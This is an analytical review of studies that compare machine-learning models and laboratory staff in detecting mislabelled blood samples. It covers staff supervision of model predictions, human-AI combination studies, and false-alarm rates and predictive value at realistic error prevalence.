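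The experts' AUCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.82. They averaged 0.72 on one half of the pairs and 0.73 on the other, while the network scored 0.88 and 0.95. At a specificity of 75%, the experts caught 62% of the errors in one half and 65% in the other, while the network caught 84% and 100%. The 100% was partly luck, because that half happened to contain no errors close to the expected value.

*Reducing Costs and Improving Outcomes by Reducing Medical Errors* (Doctor and Strylewicz, 2008) gives slightly different figures for what is evidently the same experiment. It reports that 37% of the pairs were mismatched and that the average expert AUCs were 0.74 and 0.76. By its analysis, the network did significantly better than seven of the eleven experts and worse than none. The journal version, *Detecting ‘Wrong Blood in Tube’ Errors* (Doctor and Strylewicz, 2010), adds a test on data from a national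 health survey. According to Lorde and colleagues, the network also beat a commercial error-detection program in that test.

The eleven experts faced an unfair test, however. Strylewicz generated the correct pairs from an equation:

HbA1c = 4.22 + 0.01604 × glucose + random variation

The network learned this relationship from 10,000 pairs that he had made with the same equation. The experts' instructions gave the average and spread of each measurement, but not how HbA1c depends on glucose. Suppose a pair has a glucose of 90 mg/dl and an HbA1c of 6.2%. The instructions gave an average HbA1c of 5.9% with a standard deviation of 0.2, so 6.2% is an unremarkable 1.5 standard deviations above average. But the equation predicts 5.66% for that glucose. Judging by the training data, correct results scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the reported value is 2.7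 standard deviations too high. An expert could match the network only by already knowing roughly how steeply HbA1c rises with glucose.

The network also suited the data, because it is built for straight-line relationships with bell-curve scatter and Strylewicz had generated the data in that form. Results from real patients fit it less well. He notes that the link between glucose and HbA1c changes with treatment and with the stage of the disease.

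He also could not check who the volunteers were, since they were anonymous. He was confident that they were qualified because they had performed reasonably well, but that argument is circular when their performance is in question. He excluded four people who had given the same answer to every question, which helped the experts because each of the four would have scored 0.5 and lowered the average.

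Strylewicz and Doctor (2009), in *Detecting Errors in a Central Laboratory*, fixed several of these problems. They used real results from a diabetes trial, included each person's previous results, and recruited all three laboratory experts from the Northwest Lipid Research Laboratories. Each expert judged 200 sets, with AUCs of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.72, compared with 0.79 for the network. The experts were generally overconfident in their ability to detect errors.

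So with real data and known professionals, the network's lead shrank to about 0.07. Strylewicz and Doctor call the difference significant for all three experts. With standard errors of 0.03 for the network and 0.04 for the experts, that would not be true if each had read different cases, so the claim depends on their having read the same ones, which makes the comparison more precise. Lorde and colleagues class this as a study of WBIT errors, but they describe half the sets as containing an HbA1c result shifted by 1.0% or a glucose result shifted by 3.89 mmol/L, so no patient's results were replaced with another's.

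### Fifty reviewers and a chemistry panel

Farrell's *Identifying mislabelled samples* used results swapped between real patients from the EUC panel, which most hospital laboratories run all day. Volunteer laboratory staff and the models had to decide whether two sets of EUC results, taken within seven days of each other, came from the same person. Farrell trained eight models on 127,256 sets and tested them on another 14,140. The volunteers reviewed 500 of the test sets, chosen at random.

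The staff were right on 77.8% of the sets of results. The best of the eight models, a neural network, was right on 92.1%, and the worst, a deliberately simple decision tree, was right on 86.5%.

The tree's result is the more surprising of the two because, although the tree was simple, its performance was closer to the neural network's than to the staff's. This suggests that much of the staff's disadvantage came from combining the numbers inconsistently. A person could in principle work through a simple tree on paper, but doing so for every sample would be tedious.

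With only 500 sets, chance could have moved the staff figure somewhat. If every answer were independent, the usual formula would give a standard error of

√(0.778 × 0.222 ÷ 500) = 0.0186

and a 95% confidence interval of 77.8% ± 3.6 points, or 74.2% to 81.4%. But the answers are not independent. According to Lorde and colleagues, 50 laboratory professionals took part, and some of them were presumably better at this than others. Ten answers from one careful reviewer reveal less about laboratory staff in general than ten answers from ten different people, so an interval that treats them alike is too narrow.

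How much too narrow the interval is depends on how strongly answers from the same reviewer are correlated. The table shows the interval for different correlations, assuming that the 50 reviewers divided the sets and judged ten each. A correlation of 0 means that all reviewers are equally good, and 1 means that each reviewer gets either everything right or everything wrong.

| Correlation | Equivalent number of independent answers | 95% interval for staff accuracy |
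|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 74.2% to 81.4% |
| 0.1 | 263 | 72.8% to 82.8% |
| 0.3 | 135 | 70.8% to 84.8% |
| 1 | 50 | 66.3% to 89.3% |

Even a correlation of 0.3, which would mean very large differences between colleagues, leaves the whole interval below the simple tree's 86.5%. Only the interval in the last row, which rests on an absurd assumption, reaches 86.5%, and it is still below the neural network's figure. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap.

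Lorde and colleagues report the staff figure as 77.8 ± 4.6% without defining the second number. Their ± 0.44% for the neural network matches a 95% interval calculated on 14,140 sets, so ± 4.6% may also be a 95% interval. If so, it is wider than the simple formula gives, which could be because Farrell allowed for differences between reviewers.

### Blood counts

Farrell and Giannoutsos (2022) repeated the exercise with blood counts in *Machine learning models outperform manual result review*. They trained the same eight kinds of model on 101,015 sets of samples, again with a previous result from within seven days, and tested the models and the volunteers on a separate 1,940 samples.

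| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | 85.7% | 80.1% | 92.1% |
| Eight models (lowest to highest) | 96.8% to 99.1% | 95.7% to 99.3% | 96.3% to 98.9% |

Staff missed about 200 of every 1,000 simulated WBIT errors, and the models missed between 7 and 43. Staff also wrongly suspected 79 of every 1,000 correctly labelled samples, compared with 11 to 37 for the models. The neural network was again the most accurate and the simple decision tree the least.

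Staff and models both did better on blood counts than on EUC, which fits the earlier finding that red cells identify a person well. The models improved far more: staff made nearly three times as many mistakes as the neural network on EUC and about sixteen times as many on blood counts. The extra measurements in a blood count probably help a reviewer less because a reviewer forms an impression from a few familiar values, while a model can easily add up a dozen small discrepancies.

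Neither study's abstract gives separate results for experienced staff. The figures therefore describe an average volunteer, and a senior scientist who has reviewed blood counts for twenty years could do much better. The Bayesian-network studies offer a little evidence on how much individuals vary. The best of Strylewicz's eleven experts had an AUC of 0.82, well above the group's average, but the network had 0.95 on the same pairs. The three experts at the Northwest Lipid laboratory performed almost identically. These studies cannot settle whether experience lets staff match the models, because they tested so few people and there is no record of how long any of them had done the work.

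### Whom the test conditions favoured

About half the cases in Farrell's comparisons were errors. Lorde and colleagues report this proportion for the EUC study. For the blood counts, the three staff percentages are consistent with each other only if about 53% of the samples that staff judged were errors.

This helped the models in one respect, because they had trained on data in which half the cases were errors, so their thresholds suited the test. In the staff's normal work, almost every label is right, so they may have accepted too many samples as correctly labelled. The blood-count figures fit this explanation, since staff were better at recognising correct samples than at catching errors.

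However, a badly placed threshold cannot explain the gap, because the models had both higher sensitivity and higher specificity, and moving a threshold raises one only by lowering the other. If the reviewers' suspicion followed two bell curves of equal width, one for mislabelled samples and one for correctly labelled ones, the ideal threshold would have raised their accuracy from 85.7% to about 87%, compared with 96.8% for the least accurate model.

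The test probably overstates how well staff detect mislabelled samples in daily work, because it contained many errors and the volunteers knew to look for them. In routine review, a mix-up is one unlikely explanation among many, and staff could not be as suspicious as they were in the test. Staff at the University of Iowa's laboratory reviewed roughly 10,300 blood counts in six months. If they had wrongly suspected 7.9% of them, they would have queried about 800 correctly labelled samples, or four or five every day. Staff who avoid that many false alarms must also miss more errors.

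The closest thing to a test of this is the 2006 experiment by Strylewicz and Doctor, where only about 6% of the sets were faulty and the experts missed many of the errors. But it had only two experts and used altered values, and 6% is 200 times Farrell's estimate of how often WBIT errors occur. Strylewicz says he does not know how the unrealistic share of errors affected the experts. To be tested at a realistic share, they would have had to read thousands of results.

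The volunteers may have been more or less accurate than they would be in routine work. They may have clicked through the cases quickly because they knew no patient would suffer. But they had no queue of urgent samples and could choose a quiet moment, which may have helped them. They may also have been keener or more confident than their colleagues.

A study by Demirci and colleagues, which Lorde and colleagues describe, suggests that time pressure considerably affects how staff judge results. It compared a neural network for autoverification with laboratory specialists' decisions during live work on 3,829 samples. Measured against those decisions, the network seemed to catch only 27.8% of the invalid results. Specialists then reviewed the disagreements without time pressure and decided that 127 results staff had accepted were invalid and nine results staff had rejected were valid. After these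 corrections, the network's sensitivity was 91%.

That study covered several kinds of error, such as contaminated samples and delayed analysis, and mix-ups were at most a small part of it. The corrected figure also overstates the network's accuracy, because the specialists re-read only the disagreements and so missed any mistake that the network and staff had both made. Still, staff had let through more than a hundred results that specialists rejected when they had time to look. If the same is true of mislabelled samples, a volunteer working without time pressure does better than the same person on a busy shift.

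A stronger objection to Farrell's comparisons is that the reviewers had only de-identified results from one panel, so they could not read the patient's notes, look at other tests or telephone the ward. Other tests can reveal a swap. A pharmacist discovered one of the swapped blood counts described earlier because the chemistry results from the same draw looked wrong. Notes can also explain a suspicious change, such as a creatinine that halves overnight because the patient had dialysis.

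Not every laboratory has access to all this information, though. Of the 28 laboratory professionals Strylewicz surveyed, 26 could see a patient's previous results when reviewing new ones, but only 12 of those 26 could also open the electronic medical record. The survey was small. It also dates from 2007, when fewer hospitals had electronic records, so the share with access to them is presumably higher now.

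If the staff had been able to phone the ward, their specificity would probably have been higher than 92.1%, because a call can clear up a false suspicion. Calls would have helped much less with the 19.9% of errors they missed, because in most of those cases the reviewer had presumably seen nothing to ask about. Other tests from the same draw could reveal some of the missed errors, but a model could use those results as well.

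The models also had the advantage of practice, which is harder to call unfair. They trained on simulated errors made in the same way as those in the test, with feedback on each one. The staff had no practice round and no feedback. Reviewers might improve a lot if they worked through a few hundred simulated mix-ups with the answers, and a laboratory could try this without much expense. But staff don't currently get such practice in their jobs, so the experiments compare a trained model with staff as they are.

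In the tests, reviewers had a chance to catch every error, but under autoverification they see only the samples that a rule has held. A model can score every sample that has a usable earlier result. The difference in errors caught between a laboratory with a model and one without could therefore be larger than the difference between a model and a reviewer judging the same results. A laboratory could also show reviewers the model's prediction, an arrangement that *Decision support or autonomous artificial intelligence* (2021) tested.

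### A task on which professionals beat a language model

People sometimes judge results better than software does. When staff take blood from an arm with a drip in it, some of the fluid can get into the tube and distort the results. Spies and colleagues simulated this contamination and tested whether GPT-4 and trained healthcare professionals could recognise it. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad (2026) report in *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* that the professionals did better, and take this as a sign of the limits of a general-purpose model on a specialised laboratory task.

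Unlike the programs in Farrell's studies, GPT-4 is a large language model. OpenAI trained it mainly to predict text, and nobody had trained it on thousands of labelled blood results. The task was also different, because contamination leaves a pattern that laboratory staff learn to recognise. For example, a saline drip raises chloride and dilutes potassium and calcium, and a glucose drip can raise glucose to an implausible level. A sample from the wrong patient has no characteristic pattern, only several changes that are each a little too large. People are probably much better at recognising a pattern they have learned than at weighing a dozen small changes together.

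Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad report that the same group later developed a model for detecting contamination from a very large set of routine chemistry panels, and that it found cases that staff had missed in ordinary practice. Lorde and colleagues describe a model by Spies and colleagues that used 54,000 samples with simulated contamination alongside more than 1.6 million real ones.

The GPT-4 result is therefore a reason not to paste blood results into a chatbot and trust the answer, but it has little bearing on purpose-built models. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and much more capable language models have since replaced it. They might do better on the same cases, but a laboratory would have to test them on its own kind of data before relying on them.

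## Staff supervising a model's decisions

A laboratory that is reluctant to let a model decide alone could ask its staff to supervise it. In supervised classification, a reviewer sees the model's prediction next to the results and makes the final decision. The aim is for the reviewer to use their knowledge of physiology to correct some of the model's mistakes. When Farrell tested this, supervision lowered the model's performance towards that of unaided staff, although he thought the idea was good in theory.

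### The experiment

For *Decision support or autonomous artificial intelligence*, Farrell reused the neural network from his EUC study. The network takes 26 inputs: the patient's age and sex, six current results, six previous results from within seven days, and the absolute and percentage change in each measurement. It returns a prediction and the probability that the prediction is right.

Fifty-one clinical chemistry staff from a network of public hospital laboratories in New South Wales volunteered. Half of them had been reviewing chemistry results for ten years or more. A web application gave each volunteer ten pairs of results, picked at random from test data in which half the pairs were simulated wrong blood in tube (WBIT) errors. The screen imitated the laboratories' information system and showed the patient's age and sex, the collection times and both sets of results. A box beside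 them gave the model's prediction, either "correct results" or "wrong blood in tube error", with a percentage confidence. The volunteers knew that the model was about 92% accurate and that the final decision was theirs.

Farrell then scored the volunteers' decisions and the model's own predictions on the same 510 sets. He reports the model's mistakes as counts. The other counts below are calculated from his percentages, which are possible only if 255 of the sets were errors and 255 were correct.

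| | Staff supervising the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.2% | 92.5% |
| Sensitivity | 73.7% | 90.6% |
| Specificity | 88.6% | 94.5% |
| WBIT errors missed (of 255) | 67 | 24 |
| False alarms (of 255) | 29 | 14 |

When staff supervised the model, missed errors nearly tripled and false alarms doubled. If each person's ten answers had a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier example, the 95% interval for supervised accuracy would be about 75% to 88%, still below the model's 92.5%.

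Supervised staff were only slightly more accurate than the unaided staff in the earlier EUC study, who were right 77.8% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. A modest benefit is still possible, since a simple 95% interval for the improvement runs from a loss of 1.6 percentage points to a gain of 8.4. But volunteers would have gained almost 15 points by accepting every prediction.

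Volunteers' accuracy did not vary significantly with their grade, years of experience or share of the working day spent reviewing results. Ten sets per person is too few to reveal a small effect, but if senior scientists could match the model, some sign of it should have appeared.

### What staff did when they disagreed

The model misclassified 38 sets, and staff corrected eight of them. Staff were right on 414 sets overall, so they must have been right on 406 of the 472 sets the model had classified correctly.

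| Model's prediction | Sets | Staff overruled it | Share overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 472 | 66 | 14% |
| Wrong | 38 | 8 | 21% |

So staff overruled the model 74 times, and 66 of those decisions made things worse. They were only 1.5 times as likely to overrule a wrong prediction as a correct one. To do any good, they would have needed to be far more selective. Overruling improves accuracy only if

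share of wrong predictions overruled ÷ share of correct predictions overruled > model's accuracy ÷ (1 − model's accuracy)

It is harder for a reviewer to help by disagreeing with a more accurate model. For this model, the right-hand side is 472 ÷ 38, or about 12, while for a model that is right 75% of the time it would be 3.

Staff overruled the model's flags more often than its all-clears, even though the flags were slightly more reliable (94% were right, against 91% of the all-clears). The model flagged 245 sets and passed 265. The totals in the first table imply that staff cancelled 51 of the flags (21%) and added flags to 23 of the sets it had passed (9%). At least 43 of the 51 cancelled flags were real WBIT errors.

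### Why supervision made the results worse

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes automation bias, in which people give a model's output too much weight relative to their own information, from automation neglect, or under-reliance, in which they give it too little.

In Sydney, under-reliance caused more errors than over-reliance: volunteers overruled 66 correct predictions and accepted 30 wrong ones. Farrell suggests that some volunteers may have felt they were competing with the model, which would have made them more likely to disagree with it. The volunteers also had only brief written instructions and no practice with the model.

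Distrust of this kind may fade. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in an American hospital system that had introduced software to detect blood clots in the lungs. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking so carefully. The study does not show which. As in Sydney, they were more likely to reject a flag than an all-clear. Over the whole period, they agreed with 84% of the software's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones.

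It is less clear that Farrell's volunteers showed automation bias. They correctly judged only 21% of the 38 sets of results that the model got wrong, which Farrell points out is much worse than chance. But chance is a harsh standard here, because the model presumably goes wrong where the results are misleading, such as when two patients have similar results or when one patient's kidneys fail overnight. A person reading the same results would often be misled even without seeing the model's prediction. Showing that the prediction led the volunteers astray would require unaided reviewers to judge the same 38 sets and do better.

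There is firmer evidence from radiology that wrong advice can mislead experts. Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%, according to a summary in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). The effect was smaller among experienced radiologists, but they were still misled.

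A reviewer can also misuse the confidence figure by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the model is 80% confident that a sample is correctly labelled, which means odds of 4 to 1. The reviewer notices that creatinine has halved, and judges that such a fall is six times as common in mix-ups as in correctly labelled samples. If the fall were new evidence, the odds would become 4 to 6, and a mix-up would be more likely than not. But the model's figure already reflects the fall, along with everything else in the panel, so the 80% should stand.

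Agarwal and colleagues found this habit in an experiment with 227 radiologists, who judged chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. The system was more accurate than 78% of them, yet its predictions did not improve their average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of what they had seen in the image, so they counted some evidence twice. The predictions helped when the system was very confident and worsened performance when it was uncertain. By the researchers' analysis, double counting could have caused this harm but under-reliance alone could not, because someone who gives good advice too little weight still gains a little from it.

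One possible remedy is for AI to read the cases where its confidence is high and leave the rest to clinicians, as Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers on the X-ray study, has proposed, according to the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. Farrell divided his 510 sets into five groups by the model's confidence and found that reviewers were significantly less accurate than the model in every group, including the one where its confidence was lowest. This is not quite a test of Rajpurkar's scheme, since the reviewers always saw the model's prediction, but it suggests that samples that are difficult for the model are also difficult for people.

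### Supervision in other fields

Farrell's result is typical of studies in which the AI is better than the people who supervise it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, combinations scored 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of people or AI alone.

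That average combines two opposite results. Adding people lowered performance by 0.54 where the AI was better than they were, but where the people were better, the combination outperformed either alone by 0.46. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in Farrell's test. The table shows his figures alongside those for two tasks from one of the pooled studies, which used the same design for both tasks.

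| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting mislabelled EUC samples | 77.8% | 92.5% | 81.2% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest an explanation: people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's, and people who are worse at it do not. Laboratory staff are in the same position as the readers of hotel reviews, but they made less use of the help. The readers closed more than three quarters of the gap between themselves and the AI, and the laboratory staff closed less than a quarter. (Farrell's unaided figure comes from an earlier group of volunteers, so his comparison is looser.)

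Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, so a better display would probably not have helped Farrell's volunteers. A later analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, is slightly more encouraging. It drew on 420 papers and covered only generative AI. People with AI again outperformed people alone, this time by 0.53, and by more when the AI explained itself. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures call for some caution. The 2024 analysis found the same pattern in a mostly different and older set of studies.

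Doctors who consult language models have also not clearly outperformed the models alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76% and doctors without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial that Everett and colleagues published in 2026, in which AI advice improved doctors' diagnoses whether it came before or after their own opinion, but doctors with AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

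In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 American doctors to write management plans for difficult cases, some with help from GPT-5.4. The help improved the plans, but they still scored below those of leading models working alone, and the doctors often left out good suggestions that GPT-5.4 had made. Adding all of its suggestions to the doctors' plans would have produced higher scores than either the doctors or the model achieved. A laboratory reviewer cannot combine answers in this way, because a sample is either flagged or not, and when the reviewer and the model disagree, only one of the two decisions can be used.

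### Farrell's argument for autonomous flagging

Farrell concludes that laboratories should consider letting these models flag samples on their own. Finding a mix-up in an EUC panel means weighing changes in six measurements together with the time between samples and the patient's age and sex. He thinks staff fall back on rules of thumb or intuition, while a model can do the whole calculation. Since staff review made the model's results worse at every level of confidence, he sees no group of samples for which it would help.

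The argument is strong when reviewers only reread the numbers the model used. They can improve on the model only by interpreting those numbers better, and in Farrell's comparisons on simulated WBIT errors, staff interpreted them worse than the model did.

Raising the model's threshold seems a better way to reduce false alarms than letting staff cancel flags. Half of Farrell's samples were errors, but in practice most flags are false alarms, so staff who cancelled flags would usually be right, as would anyone who cancelled them at random. If staff in the experiment had reviewed only the 245 flagged sets, their cancellations would, on the most favourable reading of the figures, have removed eight of the 14 false alarms and 43 real errors, leaving six false alarms and 188 errors caught. Raising the threshold until the model also caught 188 errors would leave only about three false alarms, if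 the model's scores follow two bell curves of equal width. That assumption fits its published AUC, sensitivity and specificity well. The numbers are small, and staff might cancel flags more accurately in real work, but nothing in the experiment favours letting them cancel flags over raising the threshold.

The argument doesn't extend to a person who brings new information, which Farrell's volunteers did not have. In the X-ray experiment, Agarwal and colleagues separately varied whether radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the clinical history, which included the referring doctor's reason for the scan and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The history improved the radiologists' average performance, but the predictions did not.

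In a laboratory, testing blood groups can separate real mix-ups from false alarms in a way that rereading sodium and creatinine results cannot. Suppose a model flags 100 samples, ten of which are real mix-ups, and two randomly chosen patients have the same ABO group 40% of the time. If staff test the blood group of each flagged tube and of the patient's previous sample, about six of the ten mix-ups will show a mismatch, which is close to proof of an error. The 90 correctly labelled samples will all match. About four of the remaining 94 flagged samples will be real mix-ups, so the chance of an error in each drops from 10% to about 4%.

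A phone call to the ward can explain a suspicious change in results. But if the laboratory only asks whether the label is right, a nurse who labelled the wrong tube will usually say yes in good faith, so a yes is a poor reason to cancel a flag.

Farrell wants to keep staff in the process, but he wants them to stop second-guessing the prediction and spend their time investigating flagged samples, which the model cannot do. Researchers have rarely tested giving the person and the model separate tasks in this way. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that had assigned separate parts of a task in advance. In those three, the combination outperformed the better of the person and the model alone by 0.22, but with so few results the true effect could easily have been negative. In their 2026 analysis, combinations with some division of labour did significantly better than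 those without. They call this finding exploratory, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

### The case for keeping people involved

Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad are less willing to let models act alone, and conclude that safe use of AI in clinical chemistry needs the continued involvement of laboratory professionals. They insist most firmly on human review for language models, which can invent plausible statements. For other systems, they want oversight to match the risk. A model that acts without routine review needs stronger testing beforehand, predefined performance limits and a fail-safe, because a new analyser, a different batch of reagent or a change in the patients can make it less accurate.

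Day and colleagues also found that once an AI system had influenced people's classifications, those classifications entered the data for the next version and affected how good that version appeared to be. To test its model fairly, a laboratory therefore needs some cases that people have judged without seeing the model's answer.

Healthcare workers and the public have related worries. One person interviewed for *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* warned that "the machine will only know what it knows", and another wanted clinicians to be able to override it or add information. Respondents in *Public Awareness of and Attitudes Toward the Use of AI in Pathology* largely supported AI assistance in cancer diagnosis as long as people checked it.

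Some evidence also suggests that people can improve results by checking a model's output. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested people who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. With AI help, they typically marked individual events no better than the AI alone. But when they used a transparent version of the AI for a final quality check, they frequently did better than the AI alone on the total counts that matter to doctors. The researchers favour keeping people involved for this reason, and because people cope better with unusual cases and can be held accountable.

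Most of these concerns are compatible with autonomous flagging. Staff can monitor the model's overall performance, investigate its flags and switch it off without having the power to cancel a flag because the numbers look fine to them. The interviewee mentioned overriding the model together with giving it additional information, but the two are very different, and Farrell's results are evidence only against overriding it without new information.

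The concern about unusual cases is harder to answer, because Farrell took his test samples from the same hospital and period as the training data. The model was therefore never tested under conditions it had not been trained for. If a faulty calibration raised every creatinine result one morning, an experienced scientist might realise within an hour that the flags were wrong. The experiment did not test this, but staff noticed only eight of the model's 38 ordinary mistakes, which is some reason not to rely on them alone. An automatic alarm on the daily number of flags would be a sensible addition.

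### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would separate rereading from new information, as the X-ray study did. Laboratory staff would judge samples under four conditions:

- with the panel results only
- with the results and the model's prediction
- with the results and whatever else they can find out on a normal shift, including other tests from the same draw, the notes and a call to the ward
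- with all of these together

The model would classify the same samples alone. If Farrell is right, staff in the second condition would again do worse than the model. Professionals in the fourth condition would do better than the model if they contribute something it lacks.

Each reviewer should give an opinion before seeing the prediction and another afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends that trials record the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and count the changes from right to wrong as well as the corrections. Farrell's volunteers gave only a final answer, so we can't tell how often they changed their minds when they accepted the 30 wrong predictions. Because giving an opinion first may make people less willing to change it, some reviewers should see the prediction straight away for comparison.

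Far fewer than half of the samples should be mislabelled, so the experiment has to be large. Distinguishing a sensitivity of 80% from one of 90% at the usual significance level and power takes roughly 200 errors per condition. At the natural error rate of 0.03%, that means about 670,000 samples per condition. If the researchers planted simulated errors at a rate of 1 in 200, using dummy patient names so that no real record was affected, 40,000 would be enough. Reviewers would still see errors more often than in real life, but not often enough to keep them as suspicious as a test with 50% errors would.

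The trial should also run for more than a year, since the radiologists' willingness to reject flags was still changing in the second year. Besides sensitivity and specificity, it should measure how many errors staff stop before the results reach a doctor, how long correct results are delayed, and how many minutes of staff time each detected error takes. The researchers should also make the model fail on purpose, for instance by giving it creatinine results that are all 15% too high, and record whether the staff or an automatic alarm notices first.

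## Tests at realistic error rates and in other hospitals

About half the samples in Farrell's experiments were mislabelled, and his test samples came from the same hospital as his training data. In daily work almost every label is right, so a laboratory considering a model also needs to know how many of the model's flags will be real errors. If the model was developed elsewhere, the laboratory needs to know whether it works on its own patients and analysers. Only a few studies have tested either.

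### Why the PPV depends mostly on specificity

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged sample is an error:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

For Farrell's example of a model with 99% sensitivity and specificity, at a prevalence of 0.03%, this becomes

PPV = (0.99 × 0.0003) ÷ (0.99 × 0.0003 + 0.01 × 0.9997) = 0.000297 ÷ 0.010294 = 2.9%

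In 100,000 samples, that is about 30 correct flags and 1,000 false alarms.

The same rule is easier to use in the form of odds:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

Before a flag, the odds that a sample is mislabelled are 1 to 3,332. A flag from this model multiplies those odds by 99, to about 1 to 34. This is strong evidence by most standards, but mislabelling is so rare that a flagged sample is still probably labelled correctly.

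A more sensitive model would barely improve the odds that a flagged sample is mislabelled, because sensitivity can only rise from 99% to 100%. The false alarm rate can fall much further, and each time it halves, those odds double. The table keeps sensitivity at 99% and prevalence at 0.03%.

| Specificity | False alarms per 100,000 samples | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1,999 | 1.5% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 2.9% |
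| 99.9% | 100 | 22.9% |
| 99.99% | 10 | 74.8% |

In a test set where half the samples are errors, the models in the second and third rows would have almost the same accuracy (99% and 99.45%), even though one gives staff ten times as many false alarms as the other.

Some researchers have estimated a PPV by assuming an error rate, and the resulting PPV means little without that rate. Sürmeli and colleagues assumed that 0.5% of samples are errors, based on one estimate of 0.43% that includes undetected errors. Jackson and Cervinski used the same 0.5% rate in *Development and characterization of neural network-based multianalyte delta checks* to get the PPV of 42% for their basic chemistry panel. At Farrell's rate of 0.03%, the same network at the same threshold would have a PPV of about 4%.

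### Three errors among 11,000 samples

Graham's team at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia trained its models on balanced data but also tested at a realistic error rate (Graham and Master, 2025, *A multianalyte machine learning model to detect wrong blood*). Its best model used gradient boosting and classified roughly 97% of samples correctly on balanced data. For the more realistic test, the team took about 11,000 samples that the model had never seen and removed simulated errors until only three were left, or about 1 in 3,700.

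They then tried several thresholds in turn. In his talk, Graham gives the PPV at three of them and the number of false alarms at the first. The other false-alarm counts in the table follow from the PPVs.

| Threshold | Errors caught | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3 of 3 | 61 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 3 of 3 | about 31 | just under 0.09 |
| Higher | 3 of 3 | about 11 | about 0.21 |

When the team raised the threshold further still, the model missed one of the three errors.

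Eleven false alarms in 11,000 samples is a specificity of about 99.9%. At that rate, the model would raise about 20 false alarms in a month at the Iowa laboratory, where the platelet delta check held 349 samples. (This assumes that the model could score every sample, which it can't.)

Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad report PPVs ranging from 0.01 to 0.67 for blood counts that include a breakdown of the white cells by type, and from 0.01 to 0.75 for those that don't. The top values look like the fractions 2/3 and 3/4. If they are, each reflects only one false alarm, and a second would have lowered 0.67 to 0.50.

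Three errors are also too few to measure sensitivity. If a model catches all three, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 29% to 100%. The team could have avoided this by measuring sensitivity on all of its held-out simulated errors, presumably thousands, and specificity on the correctly labelled samples. Bayes' rule would then give the PPV for any error rate without discarding data.

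The PPV of 0.21 is probably a little too high for another reason. Graham's team chose the highest threshold that still caught all three errors, then measured the PPV on the same samples. Three different errors would have led to a different threshold, and one might have scored so low that catching it meant dozens more false alarms. The usual precaution is to choose the threshold on one set of samples and measure the PPV on another.

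The error rate in the test came from the literature, and the hospital's own rate may be lower. Graham and Master report that their model has found clearly fewer suspected errors since the hospital introduced positive patient identification. If barcode scanning had cut the rate to 1 in 20,000, a model with a specificity of 99.9% would have a PPV of about 5% even if it caught every error. A hospital that prevents most WBIT errors at the bedside therefore gets more false alarms for each error its model catches.

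### How many false alarms people will accept

Clinical colleagues told the Philadelphia team that an alert like this would have to be right about 20% of the time. Graham and Master describe that rate as high enough to act on, or at least to keep in mind if nobody takes a new sample. Their model reached 20% in the test with three errors.

According to Graham, laboratory staff would probably respond to a false alarm by rerunning the test to check the odd result, which delays the samples waiting behind it. They might also have to find the clinician who ordered the test and ask whether it was meant for that patient. In a large laboratory, a few false alarms a day would lengthen the wait for everyone's results.

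False alarms also have a less direct effect, alert fatigue, in which people who receive many of them start to ignore the alarms, including the correct ones. Hospital staff already work among beeping devices, pagers and pop-up reminders, and Graham did not want to add another alert that was usually wrong. Sürmeli and colleagues have the same concern about their own model and accept that its PPV may be too low for use in a clinical laboratory.

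Because of alert fatigue, a lower threshold can stop fewer errors even though it flags more of them. The number of errors stopped is

errors stopped = errors flagged × share of flags that staff follow up

Suppose a low threshold flags 28 of 30 errors but also raises 1,000 false alarms, and staff are so tired of the alarms that they investigate only half the flags. They stop 14 errors. A high threshold flags only 24 errors but raises 100 false alarms, and staff investigate 90% of the flags and stop about 22 errors. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how the follow-up of WBIT flags changes with the PPV. A laboratory could measure this fairly easily by recording what staff do with each flag.

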